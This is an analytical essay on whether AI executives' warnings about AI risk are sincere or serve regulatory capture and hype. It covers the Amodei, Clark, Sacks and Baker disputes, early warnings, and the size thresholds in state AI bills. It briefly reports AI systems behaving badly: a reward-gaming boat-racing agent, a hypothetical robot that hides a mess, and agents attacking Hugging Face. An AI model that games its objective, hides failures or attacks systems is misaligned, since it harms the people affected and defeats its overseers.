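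Denying that he said something doesn't show whether he wants it, so the rest of his answer matters more. He described a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and others copy it. His main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's written commitment to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic published the first one, and within months, he said, people at other companies were using it to persuade their own bosses. Anthropic also publishes its research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, even though that work sometimes has commercial value.

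This is real but limited evidence. A company trying to be the only safe developer would have good reason to keep its safety methods to itself. But earlier in the same interview, when Kantrowitz asked why Claude was so good at writing code, Amodei replied that Anthropic doesn't talk about that externally. Like most businesses, the company shares methods that make everyone's models safer but not the ones that help sell its own. Amodei also wants to influence how his competitors behave, which Huang might well describe as wanting control, and he said that being a strong commercial competitor helps with this.

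Nvidia then shifted the accusation to open source. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who condemned "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Anthropic restated its support for export controls on chips and pointed to Amodei's advocacy of a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. Neither point dealt with open source. In the interview Amodei had called it a "red herring" for competition, arguing that customers care whether a model is good and that somebody has to pay for the computers that run it, even if the model is free. If he believes this, he has less reason to want open models banned. But he was answering Kantrowitz's question about whether customers might replace Claude with free models, a danger any chief executive would want to play down.

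Amodei was angrier about the word "doomer". His father died in 2006 of a disease whose cure rate, he said, rose from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent within the next three or four years. Amodei had moved into biology because of such illnesses, and then into AI because the biology seemed too complex for human researchers alone. He argued that someone with that history doesn't need to be told how delay harms people. He also distanced himself from people who claim to know that AI can't be built safely, and called their arguments "gobbledygook".

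The story makes it hard to believe that he is indifferent to AI's benefits. But he could want a cure and still overestimate the dangers of the technology that might find it, and his company could still profit from the warnings.

Part of what angered him was the suggestion that he wanted to slow things down. In the interview, though, he also said he would want to slow down a lot if models advanced by a few years while the techniques for controlling them stayed where they were. He said he was issuing warnings so that a slowdown wouldn't be necessary. His call for pacing in September 2026, which critics may see as a contradiction, is consistent with those statements if safety work did fall behind.

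He was less careful about his opponents' motives. After complaining that powerful people attributed "bizarre motives" to him, he said that those who wanted no regulation for ten years had dollar signs in their eyes and about $20 trillion of capital behind them, while Anthropic was worth only $60 billion. Sixteen months later the stock market valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion, so he can no longer make the comparison with that figure.

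Amodei also treated motives as fair to question when he explained why he left a previous employer. He said the company's story about its mission helped it recruit, but he came to believe the story wasn't sincere. Kantrowitz took him to mean OpenAI. Critics make a similar charge against Anthropic, except that they say its lofty talk attracts customers rather than staff. Attracting staff is also a commercial benefit, even if every warning is sincere, and Axios later suggested that Anthropic's stance on regulation might help it recruit researchers who put safety first.

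### Clark, Sacks and the October 2025 statement

Jack Clark's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), which began as a talk at a conference in Berkeley, compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes prove to be clothes on a chair. But with AI, Clark wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said some people are spending a great deal of money to persuade us otherwise.

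He supported this in two ways. First, he described an experiment from 2016, when he and Amodei were at OpenAI. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, but instead of finishing the race, the boat circled, hitting the same targets and repeatedly setting itself on fire. Clark argued that today's chatbots pose the same problem because developers still can't specify exactly what they want. Second, he pointed to Anthropic's latest model, which showed more signs of seeming to know that it was a tool. The boat is good evidence that a system can pursue the wrong goal but much weaker evidence for a "creature", and Clark wrote that his policy views didn't depend on whether the systems were really self-aware.

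A reader looking for a capture strategy could find evidence of one in Clark's essay. He expected some kind of crisis, wrote that one would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and wanted policy ideas ready for it. But his requests were mild. He urged the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, monitor effects on mental health and child safety, and publish details about models that behave in unintended ways. Most of these measures concern people living now, so he also had an answer to the distraction charge, though Sacks wasn't making it.

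Sacks replied on 14 October by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering and regulatory capture. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. According to The Decoder, he said the company had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act, and that a single federal standard would be better. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that modest rules now could prevent the kind of harsh, reactive regulation imposed on nuclear power. Gizmodo quotes him telling Sacks on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation.

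These replies dealt with startups and state laws. Clark didn't use them to defend his description of AI as a creature, which had provoked Sacks.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic on 20 October. He called it "one of the good guys" and said that it was trying, along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, to deploy AI safely. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he also said Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had invested in Anthropic. He was right to disclose the stake, but it meant he stood to gain from the company's good name. His defense of Anthropic's character is also weak evidence about whether SB 53 hurts startups.

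Sacks's reply was no more relevant. He called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Donald Trump. He then said the real issue was Anthropic's plan to bring in "Woke AI" and other AI regulation through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Within a week the accusation had shifted from market power to party politics, so Anthropic could not rebut it by citing a law's threshold exemption.

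The company formally answered the next day with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Amodei (2025) did not name Sacks or use the words "regulatory capture", but Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* reported that Sacks's post had prompted the statement. Much of the statement listed federal contracts and points of agreement with Trump. On political bias, Amodei cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less biased than most competitors' models.

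He gave two answers to the claim about startups. The first was that SB 53 exempts smaller companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, which anyone can check against the law and the bill's record. The second was that tens of thousands of startups buy Claude, so harming them would make no sense. This reasoning applies to startups that build products on Claude but not to those that train competing models, because Anthropic's customers would have fewer alternatives if those competitors disappeared. His answer about competitors therefore depends on the exemption.

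404 Media thought Amodei wrote the statement to calm investors as a White House official attacked the company. The site had little sympathy for either side. It thought many of the industry's harshest critics would agree with Sacks that Clark's essay was self-serving, but that the point would be more convincing from someone who wasn't shaping AI policy inside the government. Amodei responded to the fear-mongering charge only by saying that Anthropic speaks honestly about risks and benefits, and he didn't mention the essay.

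### Baker's story and Amodei's reply, August 2026

The most damaging allegation, and the hardest to check, came from the investor Gavin Baker on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported that Baker interpreted the remark as describing a future in which Anthropic and the American government decide who can use very powerful AI. Sacks called it hubristic and repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

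Sasha de Marigny, who runs Anthropic's communications, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked another respondent for setting the record straight, but said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it matched Amodei's public messages. His argument no longer relied on whether Amodei had made the remark. A story that fits what people already think of a man will spread whether or not it is true, so its popularity is poor evidence that Amodei said it.

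Amodei posted a long reply on 15 August. Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't addressed the alleged remark himself, and was right that a spokeswoman's denial carries less weight than a first-hand one, since she may be repeating what her boss told her. But silence isn't an admission, and people often leave a rumour to their press office to avoid spreading it. Kahn reports Amodei as saying that a tendency for AI to concentrate power is very different from a world with only one or a few companies. That describes the future he expects and doesn't settle what he said in private. Baker named none of his sources, so neither side gave the public a way to decide.

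What Amodei offered instead was a set of general arguments.

Baker had presented a choice between regulating AI, which he said would put it in the hands of a few companies and politicians, and distributing it widely. Amodei called this a false choice. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to equate regulation with capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a restraint on companies. He thought both views were too simple because the effect of regulation depends on what it contains.

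This is logically correct, but the particular rules still need to be examined. Amodei gave some examples, including exemptions for small firms and stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also cited a letter on pacing, which in his view would hold back the best models while others caught up, though he described this as the way Anthropic would prefer to implement the letter. Legislators may prefer another way, and critics are entitled to judge what they pass.

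Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He said models would wait for approval while China imposed no such delay. His argument that regulation would be slow and costly could be right even if no company captured the regulator. Kahn answered that most people are glad somebody licenses drivers, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The restaurants show that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening one doesn't take billions of dollars, so they are weak evidence about an industry that so few can afford to enter.

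**Fair institutions.** Amodei argued that institutions can spread power instead of concentrating it. He wrote that a court protects vulnerable people better than a mob does, even if it may seem stuffy and elitist. By analogy, a testing body with published standards would give a small developer something to rely on besides its connections.

This gained some support in June 2026, when the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in what Axios called an "improvised" crackdown. The restriction showed that the government could intervene without a settled procedure, and it hurt Anthropic. A company in that position has an honest reason to want predictable rules, as well as a selfish one.

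The argument holds only if the regulator is fair, so it needs a design that stops powerful companies from choosing who regulates them. Amodei endorsed Hassabis's ideas for a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. FINRA gets its money largely from the firms it oversees, which won't reassure people who fear that AI companies will write their own rules. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the new body's board, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. LeCun, the industry's best-known accuser, has won the award and could in principle sit on the board.

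Hassabis also told Axios that being classed as a frontier developer would become "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". He may have meant to encourage companies to take part, but the remark comes close to the hype charge that being treated as dangerous is good for a company's image.

Amodei argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever governments do, because of the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers spend more on computing power and data. If the best model goes to whoever can spend the most, a few rich companies will lead even without AI regulation. Open-weight models help somewhat, he wrote, but they shift power towards whoever owns the most chips.

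Altman had told Booker much the same in 2023, but he thought a small number of leading companies would be convenient to supervise. Amodei treated their power as a problem that rules should constrain, which is the better answer to someone worried about a cartel. On his account, leaving AI unregulated produces the very concentration that critics expect from regulation.

The argument creates a problem for Amodei. If the field is already small, even a modest extra barrier could matter, since losing one of five challengers is worse than losing one of fifty. The argument also depends on how long a lead lasts. If open models catch up as quickly as Erickson claims, the biggest spender gains only a short advantage, and the tendency towards concentration is weaker than Amodei suggests.

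Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings were turning Americans against AI and feeding opposition to new data centres. This is hard to reconcile with the hype charge, because if the warnings are advertising, they seem to be putting off a large part of the audience. Both complaints could be true, since the companies that buy Claude are not the people who live near data centres, but the warnings would then hurt Anthropic's business as well as help it.

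Amodei agreed that the public dislikes AI and that this is a serious problem, but denied that he or any other executive was the main cause. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said it was decades old, with ordinary people suspecting companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. He also denied having been too negative. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he pointed to essays giving equal attention to risks and benefits, and blamed that impression on social media clips of the gloomiest lines.

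He offered no polling for the claim about causes, which needs some. One could check whether attitudes to AI worsened after prominent warnings, or whether people who had never heard of Amodei were just as hostile. Old distrust and new warnings could easily reinforce each other, since a person who already suspects technology companies will take notice when one of their leaders predicts that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as Amodei did. Ma observes that Amodei and Altman had both softened their language on jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares. One would expect a company that used fear to attract investors to do the opposite, at least on jobs, although a softer message before a share sale may also be calculated.

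If Amodei is right about trust, his warnings are weaker evidence of his sincerity, because the less they hurt the industry's reputation, the less he sacrifices by making them.

**Undelivered benefits.** Amodei conceded in the post that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, Anthropic included, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and he accepted the blame. He thought talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché that most people consider deceptive, and that the remedy was to cure cancer. According to Ma, he said Anthropic was doing more work in biology and medicine and had seen "early glimmers" of results, but would avoid empty promises until it had achievements to show.

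This was an unusual thing for a chief executive to write while preparing to take his company public. He admitted exaggeration about benefits, which partly supports people who think the industry exaggerates, but the hype charge is about exaggerated danger. He then used the admission to dismiss that charge, telling critics to make this criticism "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

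### Which charge each reply meets

| Reply | Kind | Charge it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023: licences only above a capability threshold | Argument | Capture, without saying where the threshold lies |
| Hassabis, 2023: DeepMind isn't seeking capture | Denial | Capture |
| Hassabis, 2023: present harms are among three kinds of risk | Argument | Distraction, in part |
| Amodei, 2025: "outrageous lie" | Denial | Capture, in the form of a wish for control |
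| Amodei, 2025: Anthropic publishes its safety methods | Evidence | Capture, in part |
| Amodei, 2025: his father's illness | Evidence | None of the three; it answers "doomer" |
| Clark, 2025: simple rules with thresholds, like product labels | Argument | Capture |
| Amodei, 2025: SB 53 exempts smaller companies | Evidence | Capture |
| Amodei, 2025: startups are customers | Argument | Capture, but not for startups that train rival models |
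| Anthropic, 2026: Baker's story is "nonsense" | Denial | Capture |
| Amodei, 2026: false choice, fair institutions, concentration without rules | Argument | Capture |
| Amodei, 2026: crisis of trust | Argument | None of the three; it answers the complaint that warnings harm the industry |
| Amodei, 2026: benefits not yet delivered | Concession | Hype, but about benefits only |

Nearly all the evidence in these exchanges concerns regulatory capture, partly because Sacks, Huang and LeCun mostly alleged capture, and partly because a company can point to the text of a law. Nobody offered comparable evidence about hype, such as sales figures or what the companies told investors in private. The executives mainly answer the hype charge by saying they gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell.

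## Warnings made before the companies made money

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for more than a decade, argues that the leaders now raising the alarm gave "the exact same warnings" when they had no AI companies to promote. Many of them, he says, hadn't yet taken a job in the field. He makes this defence more forcefully than the executives do. Most of the early warnings are dated and still online, so anyone can check whether they came before the companies made money.

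Amodei makes a weaker claim in the second part of his essay on pacing, where he writes that he joined the field in 2014 and was working on AI's risks by 2016. This doesn't show that he was predicting disaster then, since a person can work on safety without expecting one.

### Amodei before Anthropic

On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a long conversation about strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to make superintelligent AI safe. He was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and had nothing to sell. The other participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's research fellow, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements the following January, with a 62-page edited transcript.

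Alexander dates Amodei's concern about superintelligence destroying humanity to this conversation. Amodei discussed that risk, but mostly to question Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting it. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people smile and, once it is powerful enough, covers the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found failures of this kind implausible. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei suggests that many AIs capable of ending the world might first make mistakes that stop them from being a threat. He also says he would be surprised if designers couldn't significantly reduce the risks.

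He accepted part of the theory, agreeing that a highly intelligent machine could in principle pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips. But he told Yudkowsky that they were debating, in part, the value of a separate field for studying the problem. The transcript is good evidence that he took the subject seriously when he earned nothing from it, though it does little to show that he expected a catastrophe.

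By June 2016 Amodei was working at Google Brain, Google's AI research team. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems concerning accidents, using an imaginary cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because that was quicker than going round it, or cover up a mess so that it no longer saw it. They believed AI was likely to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity", and thought that discussing superintelligent machines with the wrong goals could become needlessly speculative, but they expected the problems to matter more as AI improved. Google paid Amodei's salary, so he had some interest in AI's success, but describing how a robot might misbehave was a poor way to promote it.

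A year later, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) asked Amodei why anyone should worry about very capable AI. Amodei said he saw no reason in principle why it couldn't destroy humanity if it was powerful enough and its makers handled safety badly enough. He called this a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome, and rejected the view of some people at MIRI that it would happen by default. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as AI neared human ability. He compared safety research to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if a barbecue sometimes sets it off.

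In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with about 55 staff, and its main donors were Elon Musk, Altman and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Amodei was one of two people on its safety team. He told Wiblin he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across most tasks). Anthropic's stock market listing has since made that remark harder to believe, but the company did not exist when he made it.

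These texts don't support the phrase "the exact same warnings". In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that he wasn't trying to slow AI down, and in 2026 he called for governments to help do that. As his warnings grew stronger, his financial stake grew from nothing to a share in one of the world's most valuable companies. AI also improved enormously, and a sincere person would have become more worried as the danger came closer. The early record can't show how much of the change came from his financial stake and how much from AI's progress.

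Amodei has been more consistent about cooperation. In the interview he said he hoped to persuade AI organisations to work together as more of them joined the field, because he feared a race in which safety would suffer. Alexander quotes a New Yorker report that in 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. This effort is the closest early parallel to the 2026 pacing plan, and Amodei pursued it when he had no company of his own to protect.

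### Altman in 2015

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. A second post called for government regulation. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, which reprints both, notes that he published them before OpenAI was founded, so he didn't invent the danger or the call for regulation to protect ChatGPT.

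Sam Altman did have a financial interest in technology, as he ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups. In June 2015 he spoke at a conference organised by Airbnb. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him predicting that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He added that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research.

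Altman's line about great companies may have been a joke, but it still shows that he saw no contradiction between fearing AI and expecting people to build good businesses with it. Six months later, he and Musk announced OpenAI.

His fear was also more common by then than in 2013. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, became a best-seller in 2014, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). An ambitious investor could have picked up the idea from the book and repeated it without much conviction.

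### Legg, Hassabis and Musk

The earliest recorded warning from the group is in Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, which he wrote two years before he co-founded DeepMind. He argued that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. He thought careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. Few people outside universities took the subject seriously at the time.

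In a 2011 interview for the web forum LessWrong, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50", and said he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He had a stake by then as a co-founder of DeepMind, but the company had no product to sell, and he had raised the concern in his thesis before the company existed.

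The case for Demis Hassabis is weaker, because his best-known early acts came after he had a company. Press reports in January 2014 said that DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board when they sold the company to Google. A year later he signed an open letter that called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial" but didn't predict a catastrophe. Both acts came long before DeepMind's models earned Google much money, but the sale made DeepMind's founders rich.

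Musk, who was already wealthy from other businesses, called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat", according to *Superintelligence FAQ*. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) shows that he had given $10 million for research on such risks by August 2015.

### How much an early record can prove

The odds formula for judging an executive's sincerity also applies to early warnings. As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of people who sincerely feared AI would have left a dated record of it before they had a company to promote, and 10 per cent of opportunists would have done the same. Such a record would multiply the odds that an executive was originally sincere by six. A reader who had put the chance of sincerity at 50 per cent would raise it to about 86 per cent, and a suspicious reader who had put it at 10 per cent would raise it to 40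 per cent.

The result depends heavily on what share of opportunists would have left such a record. For a thesis in 2008 or an argument with Yudkowsky in 2013, 10 per cent may be too high. For a blog post in 2015, after Bostrom's book had sold well, a critic might say 30 per cent, and the odds would only double. A reader also can't multiply the odds by six again for each further text by the same person, since somebody who has given one talk on AI risk is likely to give another, whatever he believes.

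An executive may also have believed his warning when he first gave it but exaggerate it now. The table uses invented numbers, and it divides the 50 per cent chance that he was sincere at first into a 25 per cent chance that he still is and a 25 per cent chance that he now exaggerates.

| Type of executive | Chance before seeing the record | Chance of leaving such a record | Chance after seeing it |
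|---|---|---|---|
| Believed then and believes now | 25% | 60% | 43% |
| Believed then, exaggerates now | 25% | 60% | 43% |
| Never believed | 50% | 10% | 14% |

The record makes it much less likely that the executive never believed the warning. But an honest believer and an exaggerator remain equally likely, because both would have left the same record. Telling them apart requires evidence from recent years.

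In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades old. He allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

Altman's critics suspect him of the opposite change. A commenter on *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, thought his conduct was consistent with using the risk of extinction to win support for OpenAI, then playing it down once that was more profitable. Someone replied that he had probably believed his warnings in 2015, because they were a natural view to hold a year after Bostrom's book. The two accounts could both be true, since Altman could have believed his warnings, benefited from them, and talked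 about them less when they became inconvenient.

### Belief as a way to raise money and hire

That commenter's suspicion points to a weakness in the defence. A laboratory needs donors and talented researchers long before it has revenue, and in the 2010s some of the most useful of these people were worried about AI. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a 2010 conference that MIRI organised under its former name. Two of OpenAI's main donors, Musk and Moskovitz, also funded work on AI risk. Amodei told Wiblin that he joined OpenAI partly because it was a good place to think about safety.

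Anthropic's reputation for caution still helps it hire. Amodei writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he offers this as an example of his "race to the top".

By 2015 Altman could easily have seen that a new laboratory would attract money and staff if its founder talked about danger. It is much harder to believe that Amodei was making that calculation in 2013. He would have had to foresee that AI would become an enormous business and that safety would help him recruit, and then prepare by disputing much of Yudkowsky's case. The conversation did introduce him to useful people, or at least keep him in touch with them. Karnofsky later helped direct Moskovitz's giving, and Steinhardt was one of Amodei's co-authors in 2016.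 But most careers produce such connections, and these don't show that he was insincere.

Some people who shared the fear also criticised the laboratories. When OpenAI launched with a promise to distribute AI's benefits widely, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) mocked the plan with a story about elites who send every household instructions for building an atomic bomb, so that no country can monopolise the weapon. In the story, both hemispheres blow up within a week. Alexander, who now defends the executives' sincerity, wrote the post.

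### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but published only a small version. It feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time.

James Czerniawski, who works on technology policy at the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, treats OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a failed prediction. Writing for Blaze Media (2026), he points out that the model now looks primitive and "didn't destroy civilization". OpenAI had warned only of much smaller harms, some of which became common once better models made them easy. Still, it is fair to say that OpenAI was too cautious about GPT-2, and a forecaster who raises false alarms should expect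 people to demand more evidence next time.

An unnecessary precaution can be sincere, so the episode is better evidence of Amodei's judgement than of his honesty. It is also an imperfect example of a warning given before money was at stake, because the decision brought OpenAI a lot of publicity and the following month OpenAI created a profit-making arm to raise capital. However, Alexander describes Amodei as anxious "to the point of paranoia" inside OpenAI, constantly telling colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. Someone who only wanted headlines would have had little reason to keep saying this in private.

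### People with less to gain

Alexander also argues that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those with ties. If he is right, the companies can't have invented the danger for gain, since many people believe in it without gaining anything. His remaining argument is that such a plot would be bad business.

His main evidence is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted for AI Impacts, a research group. In 2024 they questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

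Alexander doesn't give the response rate, which matters because worried researchers may be more willing to answer a survey about the future of AI. In the group's 2023 survey, about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted replied. About 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome. These figures are too uncertain to show that independent experts are "just as concerned" as executives, and Alexander cites no matching survey of executives. The figures do show that concern about extinction is common among people who don't sell AI.

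The best-known of these people are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton left a senior post at Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 per cent. Bengio turned to campaigning the same year and warned of a "catastrophic impact". Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is misleading about Hinton, who had worked at Google for about ten years, though he gave up that job to warn people. Both men also had a personal reason to reject the warnings, which cast doubt on their life's work.

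Some researchers have left AI companies because of the risk. Alexander names three:

- Paul Christiano, the other member of Amodei's two-man safety team in 2017, left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research non-profit. He later gave a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level.
- Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he risked losing $2 million in equity, and he now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent.
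- Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up shares worth millions of dollars.

Giving up that much money is evidence of sincerity, and all three have given estimates or descriptions of the danger at least as grim as Amodei's. Coxon's warning is especially hard for Anthropic's critics to dismiss as marketing, because he accused the company of recklessness.

Czerniawski replies that leaving a company to issue apocalyptic warnings doesn't make anyone an outcast, and that alarm about AI has become "a route to celebrity and political influence". Coxon did receive a lot of attention, but he withdrew from a planned event with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, and fame may not make up for the several million dollars he gave up. Czerniawski has a stronger argument when he asks for details, such as which decisions put people in danger and which safeguards would have helped,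 because outsiders can tell from a resignation that someone is worried but not what he saw.

These witnesses are less independent of one another than they may appear. Christiano was already doing mathematical work for MIRI at the time of the 2013 transcript, and he was one of Amodei's co-authors in 2016. Alexander helped write a widely read scenario of AI catastrophe with Kokotajlo. People who have argued with each other for years may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Hinton and Bengio are better witnesses because they reached their conclusions outside that circle and late in their careers. We also hear much less from researchers who leave AI companies unworried, because they have no reason to announce it.

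### Experts who disagree

LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, says he isn't worried. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They wrote that humans have that wish because evolution favoured it, and that a machine would not have it unless somebody built it in. LeCun also doubts that the language models that companies sell today can lead to human-level intelligence. Alexander points out that LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company, which gives him a reason to play down the danger, but LeCun held these views long before he founded it.

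Skeptics of AI risk also put their views on record early. In 2015, Andrew Ng said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng led the laboratory at the Chinese company Baidu where Amodei had begun his career in AI, but the two disagreed about the risk.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may change a great deal but expect the changes to take decades, as they did with electricity. That would give companies and governments time to find and correct failures. Czerniawski takes a similar view of the recent hacking incidents, which he blames partly on badly configured test environments that developers can repair.

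The argument about drives has become harder to defend. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had built in a wish to dominate, which suggests that a system can do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal. Such damage is still far from extinction, and up to half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent. Most of them have no more to gain from reassuring the public than their colleagues do from alarming it.

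## Rules that exempt small firms

Whether the capture charge is right depends on the text of the rules. In August 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down while "advantaging" smaller competitors. He said two California bills, SB 53 and SB 1047, "completely exempt" any company below a certain revenue or training cost.

Sam Altman gave a similar reply in 2023, when he said that licences and audits should begin only above a "significant capability threshold". His rule would exempt weak models, whoever makes them, whereas Amodei's exemption depends mainly on the size of the company. If ten people found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, a test based only on company size would exempt them, but Altman's would cover them. The difference hardly mattered in 2023, because only rich companies could train strong models.

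### Who has to comply

Legislators have measured size by a company's revenue, its spending on training, and the computing power used to train a model. They measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations performed during training, usually abbreviated to FLOP. Most American bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million if chips rent for $2 an hour. This estimate assumes Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, which performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job, so the training would take about 70 million chip-hours. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations would cost a tenth as much, about $14 million. Newer chips lower both costs.

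Anthropic published a testing proposal in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* and Quartz (2026) report the same test for which firms it would cover. In October the company circulated a draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Amodei published five principles on 30 November, and Hot Air's hostile account of them matches the neutral one in InfoCom's Greek news report, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

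| Law or proposal | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train, and those who spend over $10 million on substantial fine-tuning of such a model | Follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year, report incidents within 72 hours |
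| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | All developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All: publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers. Above $500 million: also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
| RAISE Act, New York (as amended, from January 2027) | Mainly developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
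| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Developers of frontier AI | Transparency about safety |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Outside testing, a risk report every six months, incident reports within 15 days, at least one independent evaluator. The government could block a model |
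| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Developers of "frontier models", which start at 10²⁵ operations; whether the June size test also applies is in dispute | Testing, published safety plans, periodic outside evaluation. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model |
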